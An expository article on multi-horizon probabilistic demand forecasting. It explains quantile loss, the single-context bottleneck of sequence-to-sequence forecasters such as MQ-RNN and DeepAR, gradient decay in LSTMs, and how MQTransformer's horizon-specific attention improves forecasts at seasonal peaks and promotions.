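# Single-context bottlenecks in sequence-to-sequence forecasting, and direct quantile outputs compared with parametric forecasters such as DeepAR

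## Forecasting many steps ahead with stated uncertainty

Multi-horizon forecasting is the prediction of a time series at many future steps, and probabilistic forecasting attaches probabilities to the predictions. A large online retailer needs both. It decides well in advance how much of each product to buy and where to store it, so it needs weekly demand forecasts for the next 52 weeks. A single number per week isn't enough to set stock levels. A retailer that stocks to the median of demand runs short about half the time, but if it stocks to a much higher figure, it pays to store unsold goods. Buyers therefore use two figures for each week, the P50 and the P90, which demand has a 50% and a 90% chance of staying below, respectively.

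In *MQTransformer*, Eisenach, Patel and Madeka (2022) forecast demand many steps ahead, with stated uncertainty, for about two million products in Amazon's US store, using three years of demand history for training and a fourth for testing. They say that a decision-maker usually doesn't need the whole probability distribution of demand, and that the 50th and 90th percentiles are enough for many problems in operations research.

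Classical methods such as exponential smoothing fit a separate small model to each series. A retailer has thousands or millions of related series, and a product launched last week has almost no history to fit a model to. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) trains one neural network on all the series together, so forecasts for a new product can draw on the behaviour of similar older ones. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review by 80 specialists, described this kind of cross-learning as the most effective way then available to apply machine learning to large batches of series.

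### Encoder, decoder and context vector

Many neural forecasters have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses the past of the series into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the context vector, and the decoder turns that vector into forecasts. This "sequence-to-sequence" design came from machine translation, where the encoder condenses a sentence in one language and the decoder generates the translation in another.

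In the simplest version, the encoder is a recurrent network. It holds a state, which is a list of numbers, and updates it at each time step using the latest observation. The state after the last observation serves as the context vector, and its length does not depend on how much history went in. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) uses a state of 30 numbers to cover 168 hours in an electricity price forecasting task.

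A horizon is the number of steps a forecast looks ahead. The word also refers to one such future step, so the retailer's task has 52 horizons. The forecast creation time is the time step at which the model makes a forecast, using only the information available by then. Retailers make a new 52-week forecast every week, so successive forecasts overlap. For example, demand in week 30 is at horizon 10 for the forecast created in week 20 and at horizon 9 for the one created in week 21. *Forking-Sequences* (2025) notes that the same target value therefore receives many forecasts, each of which can revise the one before. Revisions that are larger than new information warrants are expensive because supply chains amplify them. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how forecast errors at the retail end expose upstream suppliers to increasingly volatile demand and force them to hold more safety stock.

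The series' own history is rarely the only input. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, sort the rest by when a forecaster can have it:

- Past inputs are quantities that nobody can measure before they happen, such as the number of customers who walked into a shop.
- Known-future inputs are available in advance for the whole forecast period. Holiday dates belong here, and so do promotions that the retailer has already planned.
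- Static inputs, such as the location of a shop or the catalogue category of a product, do not change over time.

Known-future inputs are especially important in retail. A promotion scheduled for week 47 may predict that week's demand better than the last few months of sales do. Promotions and holidays are also rare, so the most useful past example of one may be far back in the series.

The full task is to estimate the distribution of demand in each of the next 52 weeks, given the history of the series and all three kinds of input.

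### Quantiles, and how to score them

For a probability q between 0 and 1, the q-quantile of an uncertain quantity is the value that it falls below with probability q. The P50 is the 0.5-quantile, or median, and the P90 is the 0.9-quantile. A network learns to output a quantile when training penalises its errors with the quantile loss, whose other name is pinball loss. For an outcome y and a forecast ŷ, the loss is

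L_q(y, ŷ) = q · max(y − ŷ, 0) + (1 − q) · max(ŷ − y, 0).

At most one of the two terms is above zero. The loss is q per unit of the miss when the outcome is above the forecast, and 1 − q per unit when it is below. With a P90 forecast of 100 units, demand of 120 gives a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, and demand of 80 gives a loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The loss is nine times as large when the forecast is 20 units too low as when it is 20 units too high, which matches the situation of a retailer who loses nine times as much on each missed sale as on each unsold unit.

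This lopsided penalty has its lowest expected value when the forecast is the 90th percentile of demand. Suppose the forecast goes up by one small unit. The loss falls by 0.9 of that unit when demand is above the forecast and rises by 0.1 when demand is below it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected loss as long as 0.9 times the chance of demand above it is larger than 0.1 times the chance of demand below it. The two sides balance when demand has a 10% chance of landing above the forecast and a 90% chance of landing below. This holds for any shape of demand distribution, so a model trained this way doesn't need to assume one. At q = 0.5, errors in both directions are penalized equally, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

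Wen and colleagues trained their network on the sum of these losses over every forecast creation time, horizon and quantile. In a test on Amazon's weekly demand data for about 60,000 products, they forecast the P10, P50 and P90 at horizons of 1 to 52 weeks, so each forecast contained 156 numbers. Users can give larger weights in the sum to the quantiles or horizons they care about more.

The quantile loss at one level scores one quantile. To score a whole predicted distribution, forecasters commonly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It compares the predicted cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most x, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y:

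CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) means a better forecast. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, describe the CRPS as a generalisation of the absolute error. If a forecast puts all its probability on a single value, the score is the distance between that value and the outcome. The CRPS also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, so researchers can approximate it for a model that outputs only quantiles by averaging the losses over evenly spaced levels. A coarse set, such as the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, leaves out the far tails.

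Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over many products and weeks, demand should be at or below the P90 about 90% of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. A forecaster who quotes the same P10 and P90 for a toy in July and in December, both taken from the whole year's sales, may match the right frequencies over the year and mislead the buyer in both months. Forecasters therefore also look at sharpness, which Wen and colleagues measured as the average distance between the P10 and the P90. Between two calibrated forecasters, the one with the narrower band is more informative. The CRPS rewards both calibration and sharpness.

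### Two independent design choices

The output head of such a forecaster, the last layer of the network, can produce either quantiles or the parameters of a distribution family that the designer chose beforehand. A model that produces parameters is called a parametric forecaster. For counts such as units sold, a common family is the negative binomial. A mean and a shape parameter determine it completely, and every quantile follows from them. Training a parametric forecaster usually maximises the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that the predicted distributions assigned to what happened.

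Besher and colleagues describe the limitations of each kind of output. A parametric family restricts the forecast to the distribution shapes it contains, even when the data clearly depart from them. A finite set of quantiles avoids that restriction but does not specify how probability is spread between the chosen levels or beyond the outermost ones, or how the outcomes in different weeks depend on one another.

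The designer also has to decide how the model forecasts each week up to week 52. Recursive forecasting predicts one step, feeds the prediction back as input in place of the missing observation, and repeats. Direct multi-horizon forecasting predicts all the future steps together, without feeding any back. In older statistical work, "direct" means using a separate model for each horizon, but neural forecasters generally use one network for all horizons, which Petropoulos and colleagues list as the multi-output strategy.

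The two decisions are independent, and published models cover all four combinations. DeepAR, from Salinas and colleagues, outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next step, samples a value from that distribution and feeds it back into the model. MQ-RNN, from Wen and colleagues, outputs quantiles for every horizon at once. As a control, the same researchers built ML_RNN, which keeps MQ-RNN's direct decoding but outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution for log(demand + 1).

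Quantile outputs are awkward to combine with recursion because a model that predicts several quantiles has no single value to feed back. Wen and colleagues, discussing an earlier stock-price model that fed its quantiles back in, called the practice "difficult to justify". Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) still used a version of it in *Moirai 2.0*, a forecaster pretrained on 36 million series that outputs nine quantiles per time step. Moirai 2.0 is only partly recursive because each pass through the network predicts a block of many consecutive steps, and feedback happens only between blocks.

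| | Recursive | Direct multi-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Distribution parameters** | DeepAR | ML_RNN, the log-Gaussian variant of MQ-RNN |
| **Quantiles** | Moirai 2.0 | MQ-RNN |

DeepAR and MQ-RNN are in different rows and different columns of this table, so when MQ-RNN scores better on some dataset, the quantile output, the direct decoding, or their combination may be responsible. The models also differ in their decoders and training schemes. Isolating the effect of a single choice requires a comparison within one row or one column with everything else held fixed, such as MQ-RNN against ML_RNN.

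### Three claims about neural forecasters

In 2020, Eisenach and colleagues introduced MQTransformer, a successor to MQ-RNN, in a paper they revised in January 2022. MQTransformer relies on attention, which gives the decoder a weighted combination of the encoder's states at many past time steps. They made three claims about why earlier designs fell short, each about a different part of a forecaster.

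**Using one context for all horizons makes long-term dependencies harder to learn.** Eisenach and colleagues wrote that sequence-to-sequence models rely on a single encoded context for every horizon, which creates an information bottleneck. For the retailer, the history that matters for a holiday week eleven months away differs from the history that matters for next week, yet both have to pass through the same list of numbers. They were criticizing MQ-RNN, the model they built on, but the criticism applies to quantile and parametric forecasters alike.

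**Direct quantile output beats parametric models such as DeepAR on "a wide variety of tasks".** The evidence cited for this claim is the 2017 paper by Wen and colleagues. Here "the direct strategy" means that the model outputs the quantiles themselves, whereas a parametric model outputs a distribution to sample from. But Wen and colleagues use nearly the same term for decoding all horizons together. The claim could therefore be about the rows of the table above, its columns, or the comparison between DeepAR and MQ-RNN, which differ in both. Each reading needs different evidence.

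**Attention models with a recurrent decoder scale less well than the MQ family.** The Temporal Fusion Transformer of Lim and colleagues combines recurrent layers for local patterns with attention for long-range ones. Eisenach and colleagues object that it still forms one context for all horizons, and that it lacks the scaling properties of MQ-RNN and its relatives because its decoder is recurrent. By scaling they mainly mean training throughput, the amount of data a model can learn from in a given time. The MQ models get their throughput from forking-sequences, a training scheme that makes and scores a forecast at every time step of a series in one pass. The usual alternative, window-sampling, cuts the series into separate training windows with one forecast creation time each.

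## Why one context vector loses distant history

The bottleneck claim combines two criticisms, one about how information travels from the past to the forecast, and the other about whether a network can be trained to use that route over hundreds of steps.

### The route of a year-old observation

Suppose the retailer creates a forecast in week t. A good guide to next week's sales is the same week last year, which the encoder read 51 steps ago. At each step, the encoder updates its state by

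h_s = f(h_{s−1}, y_s, x_s),

where y_s is the sales figure for week s and x_s holds the other inputs. The old figure helped to set h_{t−51}. It can affect the final state h_t only through the 51 updates in between, each of which mixes in a new week and may overwrite part of what the state already held.

MQ-RNN's decoder starts from h_t. In the design of Wen and colleagues, a first feed-forward network, m_G, takes h_t together with the known-future inputs x^(f). It produces a separate context for each of the K horizons, plus one context c_a that all horizons share:

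(c_{t+1}, …, c_{t+K}, c_a) = m_G(h_t, x^(f)).

A second network then computes the quantiles for horizon k from c_{t+k}, c_a and the known inputs for that week.

MQ-RNN's separate contexts don't avoid the bottleneck, because they are all functions of the same h_t. If two products have different histories but the same h_t and the same planned promotions, they get identical forecasts at every horizon. A better decoder can't recover information about the past that h_t lacks. Eisenach and colleagues' phrase "single encoded context" therefore fits h_t, even though MQ-RNN computes many contexts from it.

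This problem is worse because the encoder finishes its summary before the decoder brings in the promotion calendar, so it can't pick out the past weeks that resemble the weeks ahead. It has to keep details of every past promotion in case one turns out to be relevant. Because such events are rare, Eisenach and colleagues consider this form of context insufficient for retail.

DeepAR, by Salinas and colleagues, has the same structure. It passes information about past observations to the forecast period through the recurrent network's state at the last observed step. The only exception is the average level of the series over the history window, which DeepAR uses directly to rescale its outputs at every horizon.

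### Capacity: one vector for every horizon

If sales repeated every 52 weeks, the forecast for next week would need sales from week t − 51. The forecast for a holiday 48 weeks away would need sales from week t − 4, when the same holiday last occurred. The state would have to hold 52 separate numbers to forecast all 52 horizons.

*A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023) gives an exact version of this argument for linear networks. Let ρ(k, s) be the weight that the ideal forecast for horizon k puts on the observation from s steps back. A linear recurrent encoder and decoder that communicate through a context of N numbers can only produce weights of the form

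ρ̂(k, s) = ψ_1(k)φ_1(s) + … + ψ_N(k)φ_N(s).

Here φ_n specifies how to compute the n-th entry of the context from the history, and ψ_n is the effect of that entry on each horizon. Written as a table with one row per horizon and one column per past step, such a sum has rank at most N, so it contains at most N independent patterns. The smallest possible error depends on the strength of the patterns the sum leaves out.

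For the repeat-last-year rule, the table has 52 equally strong patterns, so a context of 30 numbers misses 22 of them however long the training lasts. A smooth yearly wave needs only two numbers, which describe its current position. Because sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b, they are enough to continue the wave to any horizon. The size of context that a series needs therefore depends on how many independent patterns link its past to its future, and a long history does not necessarily require a large context. The proofs cover only linear networks, although the survey predicts that a similar relationship holds more generally.

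In a nonlinear network, the limit is practical, not absolute, because one real number can encode several others. For example, 0.3752 can encode sales of 37 and 52 units. A context vector of thirty 32-bit numbers has 960 bits, and a year of two-digit weekly sales needs only about 345. But the encoder would have to learn to pack the digits and the decoder to unpack them, and a small error in the packed number would corrupt all but the first digits.

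Recurrent networks don't seem to learn to store more than about one number per hidden unit. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) trained networks to reproduce a random list of 64 numbers some steps after receiving it. In every architecture they tried, networks with fewer than 64 hidden units per layer made errors, while those with more reproduced the list almost perfectly.

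Even so, Collins and colleagues concluded that memory for inputs is not what limits recurrent networks in practice. Simple recurrent networks fit more units into a given number of parameters than gated ones do, so they should have performed better if memory were the limit, but they didn't. On a language-modelling task, architectures with equal numbers of parameters but different numbers of units performed almost identically. These results suggest that capacity is rarely the first problem, but they don't settle whether that holds for forecasting, because none of the tasks required dozens of outputs that each depend on a different stretch of a long history.

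A designer can also make the state bigger. Wen and colleagues used 30 numbers for electricity, which is few by later standards. The recurrent encoders in *Forking-Sequences* have 128 or 256 units. That is ample for 52 weekly horizons, but it might be too little for an hourly forecast of a whole month, with 744 horizons, if the series were irregular enough.

### Learning: gradients over long recurrences

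A large enough state doesn't help if the network never learns what to keep in it. Training adjusts a network by gradients, which measure how much the loss would change after a small change in each internal quantity. For a forecast created at step T, the gradient at an early state h_0 is a product with one factor for every step in between:

∂L/∂h_0 = ∂L/∂h_T · ∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} · … · ∂h_1/∂h_0.

Every factor after the first is a Jacobian, a matrix of how much each entry of the new state changes with each entry of the old one. If each Jacobian scales vectors by a factor of at most γ, and γ is below 1, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as γ^T. With daily data and γ = 0.98, at most about 0.06% of the gradient remains after a year. Raising γ to 0.999 raises that limit to 69%.

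The same product also measures how much h_0 affects h_T. If a network does not retain information about last year's promotion, the gradient of its training loss therefore does almost nothing to correct this, even when that information would have improved the forecast.

Both MQ-RNN and DeepAR use a recurrent network meant to slow this decay, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state, and updates it by

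c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, g_t is the new content and i_t controls how much of it enters. The forget gate f_t contains values between 0 and 1. While an entry of f_t stays close to 1, the matching entry of the cell state survives almost unchanged, and so does its gradient. But "close to 1" has to be very close when the pattern is a year long and the data are daily. Wen and colleagues warned that series with a period of 365 days may still suffer memory loss.

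*A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* describes a related difficulty, the "curse of memory". In a linear recurrent network, the influence of a past input is a sum of exponentials in the time since it arrived. Small networks can reproduce a relationship whose dependence on the past also fades exponentially. If it fades more slowly, like a power of the lag, the known bounds on the necessary size grow very quickly as the permitted error shrinks. Conversely, under some technical conditions, linear recurrent networks can approximate a relationship efficiently only if its memory fades exponentially. Yearly seasonality doesn't fade that way, since the observation from 52 weeks ago can matter more than the one from 30 weeks ago.

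### Gradients in LSTM and Transformer encoders

An appendix to *Forking-Sequences* compares an LSTM encoder with a Transformer encoder, which replaces recurrence with attention so that any time step can draw directly on any other. The researchers generated 100 artificial series of 100 steps, each with a trend, two sine waves and noise. They had a one-layer LSTM and a two-layer Transformer forecast 12 steps ahead, and measured the size of the gradient at each of the 100 input positions. They repeated the measurement 20 times. Because the targets were random, the experiment measures how gradients travel, not how accurate the forecasts are.

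The LSTM's gradients decayed exponentially towards the early steps under window-sampling, which scored only the forecast made at the end of the series. They remained stable under forking-sequences, which scores a forecast at every step. The Transformer's gradients were about the same size under both schemes.

The appendix also derives upper limits on the LSTM's gradient at the earliest state. The limit is proportional to γ^T with window-sampling and to the average of γ, γ², …, γ^T with forking-sequences. For γ = 0.98 and 365 steps, these factors are about 0.06% and 13%, a ratio of more than 200. The derivation assumes that every step shrinks the gradient and that the losses at all forecast creation times are of similar size.

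The 13% comes almost entirely from short paths. Before averaging, a forecast created one step after the early state contributes 0.98, the next contributes 0.96, and the one created 365 steps later contributes only 0.0006. So forking-sequences gives early observations a strong training signal, but most of that signal concerns their near future. It doesn't shorten the path from last year's promotion to this year's forecast. It may help indirectly, since the same recurrent weights are used at every step and get better training overall.

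The accuracy results only partly fit the gradient explanation. Across 16 datasets, forking-sequences lowered scaled CRPS by a median of 49.3% for LSTM encoders and 24.7% for Transformer encoders. Vanishing gradients can explain why the LSTM encoders improved more, but not why the Transformer encoders improved, since their gradients didn't vanish.

### What carries over from machine translation

Translation researchers ran into both problems first. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) used one LSTM to read a sentence and another to write the translation. Having the first LSTM read the source sentence backwards raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal brings the opening words of the source close to the opening words of the translation, which gives training some short paths to start from, although the average distance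 between corresponding words is unchanged. The vector between the two networks stayed the same size, so the gain came from easier learning rather than greater capacity.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) addressed the concern that the encoder had to compress a sentence of any length into a fixed-length vector. It proposed attention over the encoder's states for the individual words, which improved translations of all lengths, more clearly for longer sentences. Eisenach and colleagues cite this work for the bottleneck and apply the argument to forecasting.

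Much of the argument carries over to forecasting, since a forecaster's context also has a fixed length. But a sales history differs from a sentence in other ways. Nearly every word of a sentence matters to its translation, whereas a seasonal series repeats itself and much of the rest is noise. Future dates are also known in advance, so a network trained on thousands of products can store the usual December rise in its weights and trigger it with a date input, which leaves h_t to record how this product differs from the others. The most recent observations are usually the most useful, and the encoder already reads them last, so reversing the input would not help.

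*MFRS* (2025) provides some evidence that known seasonality can compensate for limited memory. Its experiments shortened the history available to four forecasting models. On electricity-transformer data recorded every 15 minutes, where a day is 96 steps, the two models with a built-in daily period lost accuracy gradually, while the other two lost it much faster. On an hourly version of the data, where a day is 24 steps, all four models lost similar, small amounts of accuracy.

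A built-in period doesn't help with events that don't recur regularly. If a product had its only deep discount fourteen months ago, you can't infer how strongly it responded from the calendar or a smooth seasonal wave. Eisenach and colleagues base their argument on events of this kind, where the comparison with translation is strongest.

### Remedies without attention

The simplest remedy is to give the encoder old values again as lagged inputs, so that at step t it receives y_t and y_{t−1}, …, y_{t−D}. With weekly data and D = 52, sales from a year earlier enter h_t in a single update. Wen and colleagues used lagged inputs covering 52 weeks of demand at Amazon, 168 hours of electricity prices and 7 days of electricity load. Lags shorten the path from past values to h_t only for the variables and distances that the designer chose.

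Skip connections shorten the path from distant history to the decoder. Wen and colleagues added a linear layer that combines the current state with the previous D states, and passed the result to the decoder in place of h_t. A state from 40 weeks ago then contributes directly, without being diluted by 40 further updates. This helped, as they expected, but plain lagged inputs worked better. They explain that past values of a series are the most predictive information about its future.

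Dilated convolutions remove the recurrence. A convolutional layer computes each output from a few nearby inputs, and a dilated one leaves gaps between those inputs. If each layer combines two inputs and the gap doubles from layer to layer, nine layers cover 512 steps. A year-old daily observation then passes through nine operations instead of about 365. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* compares the two designs on a pure delay, where the output is the input from a fixed number of steps earlier. A linear convolutional network can reproduce the delay exactly, and the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the delay's length. A linear recurrent network needs at least one unit for every two steps of delay. The advantage depends on the task, since some relationships that recurrent networks represent exactly are hard for convolutional ones.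 Inputs older than a convolutional network's reach also have no effect on its output.

The encoder can also use coarser time steps. To forecast electricity load for every hour of the next month, Wen and colleagues ran the encoder on daily steps and kept the decoder hourly, so the encoder covered 56 days in 56 steps instead of 1,344. If each step retains 98% of a signal, about 32% remains after 56 steps and almost none after 1,344. However, the encoder loses detail within each day. The *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise in which a pretrained forecaster takes coarse-grained history together with the 512 most recent fine-grained points.

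These remedies mostly address learning. They give old information a shorter path into the encoder's output, but that output is still one fixed-length vector for all horizons. MQTransformer already has a dilated-convolution encoder, so Eisenach and colleagues did not consider convolutions alone sufficient. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) addresses capacity instead, with a recurrent state whose size is proportional to sequence length. New input enters the top block of the state, and each step moves the older blocks down one position. This gives the past its own place in the state, but the state is no longer a compact summary, because it grows with every extra step of history it covers.

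### How much distant history is worth

Losing distant history reduces a forecaster's accuracy only if that history was useful. Several recent studies have varied the look-back, the number of past steps a model receives. Most of the models have no recurrent encoder, so the results indicate how useful old observations are but not how many of them a context vector would lose.

Covering a full seasonal cycle in the look-back matters most. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) notes that a linear model can predict a perfectly periodic series without error once its look-back equals the period. Many benchmark studies fix the look-back at 96 steps, slightly too short for a series that repeats every 100. In *TA-SparseMG* (2026), extending the look-back from 96 to 720 steps reduced the average squared error on six datasets from 0.354 to 0.287, with the architecture and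 training settings unchanged. The forecast horizon also matters. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) reports that more models do best with long look-backs when the horizon extends to 720 steps.

Lengthening the look-back helps less as it grows, and sometimes it reduces accuracy. On the hourly transformer data in *Beyond MSE* (2025), look-backs beyond 336 steps, or two weeks, added little. Exchange rates and influenza cases followed no such simple rule and needed separate tuning. In *LETS Forecast* (2025), accuracy on three datasets typically improved up to about 512 steps and then got worse. The paper attributes the decline to older observations no longer resembling recent ones. For series like that, a context vector that loses distant history may do no harm. *M²Weather* (2026) tested weather forecasts with shorter histories of 24 to 96 hours.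 Most models did best with the longest history, but the most accurate model's error stayed between 0.305 and 0.312.

Pretrained forecasters show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), forecasts of building occupancy were poor with 48 hours of context or less and kept improving up to 480 steps, or five working days. The model had been pretrained with contexts of at most 512 steps. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) gives an example where a context of 2,048 steps can miss a periodic pattern, and recommends longer contexts of up to 8,192 steps as more robust for general use.

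*Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) ran the most extensive test, using ten forecasting tasks of at least 50,000 time steps each. It gave each pretrained model progressively more of the recent past, up to the entire series. No model scored better overall with a context longer than the longest it was trained on, although scores on individual tasks sometimes peaked at longer contexts. Beyond that length, the attention-based models got worse at different rates. One model, TiRex-2, neither lost nor gained accuracy with the extra history.

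## Attention that builds a separate context for each horizon

An encoder computes a state for every week it reads, but MQ-RNN's decoder starts from only the last one. Attention lets the decoder use the earlier states too, by forming a weighted average of the past states for each future week. The weights can differ from one future week to the next.

### Queries, keys and values

The calculation uses three kinds of vector. A query describes the week to forecast, for instance as a December week with a promotion. Each past week has a key, which describes that week in comparable terms, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Attention then takes three steps:

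1. It scores each past week by the dot product of the query and that week's key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when both vectors have large entries in the same places.
2. It converts the scores a_1, …, a_t into positive weights that add up to 1. The usual formula is the softmax, w_s = exp(a_s) / (exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_t)).
3. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the context.

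Training determines what counts as a match by adjusting the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, which are linear transformations of the network's internal vectors. Many models run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Attention helps with both weaknesses of a single context. Last year's state enters the context through one weighted sum instead of 51 updates, and the gradient returns by the same short route, although it is weak for any week whose weight is close to zero. Arik and Pfister (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, give last year's sales as an example of information that attention can use directly. Capacity also matters less. Repeating last year's sales needed 52 numbers in a shared context, but with attention each horizon can put all its weight on the week 52 weeks before its own date,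 so each context needs only one number.

### How MQTransformer matches future weeks to past ones

MQTransformer builds on MQ-CNN, a version of MQ-RNN that replaces the recurrent encoder with dilated convolutions. Let r_s be a vector that encodes the events of week s, such as holidays and promotions. For a forecast created in week t, MQ-CNN's context for horizon k has the form

c_{t,k} = f(h_t, r_{t+k}).

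It depends on the last state and on the events of the target week. Eisenach and colleagues replaced this with

c_{t,k} = f(h_1, r_1, …, h_t, r_t, r_{t+k}),

which also depends on every earlier state and on the events of every earlier week, back to a maximum look-back L. They call the mechanism horizon-specific attention. Its ingredients are

query_{t,k} = [h_t; r_t; r_{t+k}], key_s = [h_s; r_s], value_s = h_s,

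where the semicolons join vectors end to end. The score of past week s and the resulting context are

A_{t,k}(s) = (W_Q query_{t,k})ᵀ (W_K key_s),

c_{t,k} = Σ_s A_{t,k}(s) W_V h_s, with s running from t − L to t.

These formulas use the scores directly as weights and show no softmax. The worked example below adds one, as most attention layers do.

All 52 horizons share the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of horizons, and what the model learns about promotions two weeks ahead also applies to promotions forty weeks ahead. Because the matrices are shared, the score is the sum of a part that comes from h_t and r_t, which is the same for every horizon, and a part that comes from the event encoding r_{t+k}. Only the event encoding makes the contexts differ, so two future weeks with identical encodings get identical contexts.

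MQTransformer also computes one context from h_t that all horizons share, as MQ-RNN does. Its output layers combine this shared context with the horizon-specific ones.

Eisenach and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a product that had a promotion in week T − 3 and has another planned for week T + 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores five past weeks for two of the future weeks like this:

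| | T − 4 | T − 3 (promotion) | T − 2 | T − 1 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for T + 1, no promotion | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight for T + 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Score for T + 2, promotion | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight for T + 2 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The two rows of scores differ only in the promotion week, which the softmax gives a weight of 76% for week T + 2 and 2% for week T + 1. If one entry of each week's value vector is that week's sales, 180 units in the promotion week and 100 in every other week, that entry of the context is about 161 for week T + 2 and 102 for week T + 1.

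MQ-CNN has to forecast week T + 2 from h_T and the fact that a promotion is coming. It can do as well as the attention model if h_T still records how strongly customers responded to the promotion in week T − 3. h_T may well retain this after three weeks, but is much less likely to after forty weeks and several other events. If a product has never had a promotion, neither model has a past response to retrieve, and both must rely on what they learned from other products.

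### Positions learned from events

Attention ignores order. If you shuffled the past weeks, keeping each week's key and value together, the context would stay the same, so the keys have to contain information about position. Standard transformers add either a fixed pattern of sine waves or a learned vector for each position up to some maximum length. The retailer's forecast needs information about which weeks a product was on promotion, and neither method provides it.

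MQTransformer learns its encodings from indicator variables, which are 1 in weeks with a given event and 0 otherwise. The encoding has two parts:

- A global part covers events that affect all products, such as holidays. It comes from convolutions that run both forwards and backwards in time, so a week's encoding can reflect a holiday two weeks later. This doesn't leak information, because the retailer knows the holiday dates in advance.
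- A local part covers events specific to one product, such as its promotions. A small network computes it separately for each week.

Earlier MQ models received hand-made features that counted the weeks to the nearest holiday or promotion. Learned encodings can represent less regular effects, such as sales that rise for three weeks before a holiday and collapse the week after. Eisenach and colleagues show why the local part of the encoding matters with an example of two products in the same holiday season, only one of them on promotion. If both had the same encoding, attention could not direct the promoted product to its past promotions.

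The method depends on the event calendar. If the retailer has not yet planned next autumn's promotions, r_{t+k} does not contain them, so the query for those weeks looks like the query for ordinary weeks.

### Attention to earlier forecasts of the same week

MQTransformer also has a decoder self-attention layer, which addresses needless forecast revisions rather than the bottleneck. Suppose demand has been 50 units every week, but a model's forecasts for a given date alternate between 40 and 60 as the date approaches. The model is making each forecast without accounting for the errors in its previous ones. Decoder self-attention lets the model use the contexts behind its earlier forecasts for the same date. For example, at horizon 9 in week 21, it can use the context from horizon 10 in week 20, since both refer to week 30.

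In *MQ-Transformer*, a later workshop version of the paper, Chen, Dicker and colleagues (2022) measured excess volatility, the amount of forecast revision beyond what the gain in accuracy justifies. MQTransformer had 32% as much as MQ-CNN, but 202% when decoder self-attention was left out. So the horizon-specific attention and learned encodings improved accuracy but doubled excess volatility, and decoder self-attention then brought it below MQ-CNN's level.

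### Accuracy on two million products

Eisenach and colleagues tested these changes on their Amazon demand data, with MQ-CNN as the baseline. The table gives quantile losses divided by MQ-CNN's, so 0.945 means a 5.5% lower loss.

| Weeks scored | MQTransformer, P50 | MQTransformer, P90 | Without decoder self-attention, P50 | Without decoder self-attention, P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.983 | 0.963 |
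| Seasonal peak 1 | 0.865 | 0.667 | 0.881 | 0.688 |
| Seasonal peak 2 | 0.957 | 0.884 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Seasonal peak 3 | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.837 | 0.892 |
| After a peak | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Promotion type 1 | 0.945 | 0.800 | 0.969 | 0.824 |
| Promotion type 2 | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.895 | 0.762 |
| Promotion type 3 | 0.949 | 0.837 | 1.075 | 1.004 |

The overall gain is modest, and most of the large gains are at seasonal peaks and promotions, where the P90 loss fell by up to 33%. The bottleneck argument implies this pattern. The last state already contains most of what the forecast needs in an ordinary week, so retrieving older history helps mainly in weeks with rare events, when the useful history is further back.

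The two right-hand columns are more informative about the bottleneck because they show results without the layer that deals with revisions. At seasonal peak 1, they retain 31 of the 33 percentage points gained at P90. At seasonal peak 2, they retain less than half of the gain. For promotion type 3, the model without decoder self-attention was slightly worse than MQ-CNN at P90 and 7.5% worse at P50, so better access to history alone did not help there.

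Extra parameters don't explain the gains. MQ-CNN has about 917,000 parameters, and MQTransformer without decoder self-attention has about 909,000. In another variant, decoder self-attention covered the earlier forecasts for all dates instead of just the same date. That variant had 2.8 million parameters but a higher P90 loss than MQTransformer in every row of the results table.

A yearly event that is k weeks ahead last took place about 52 − k weeks ago, so a forecast made shortly before the event needs the oldest information. If distant history is the difficulty, attention should help most at short horizons, and it did. With attention, the P90 loss at seasonal peak 2 was 0.850 of the baseline for horizons of up to six weeks, compared with 0.884 over all horizons.

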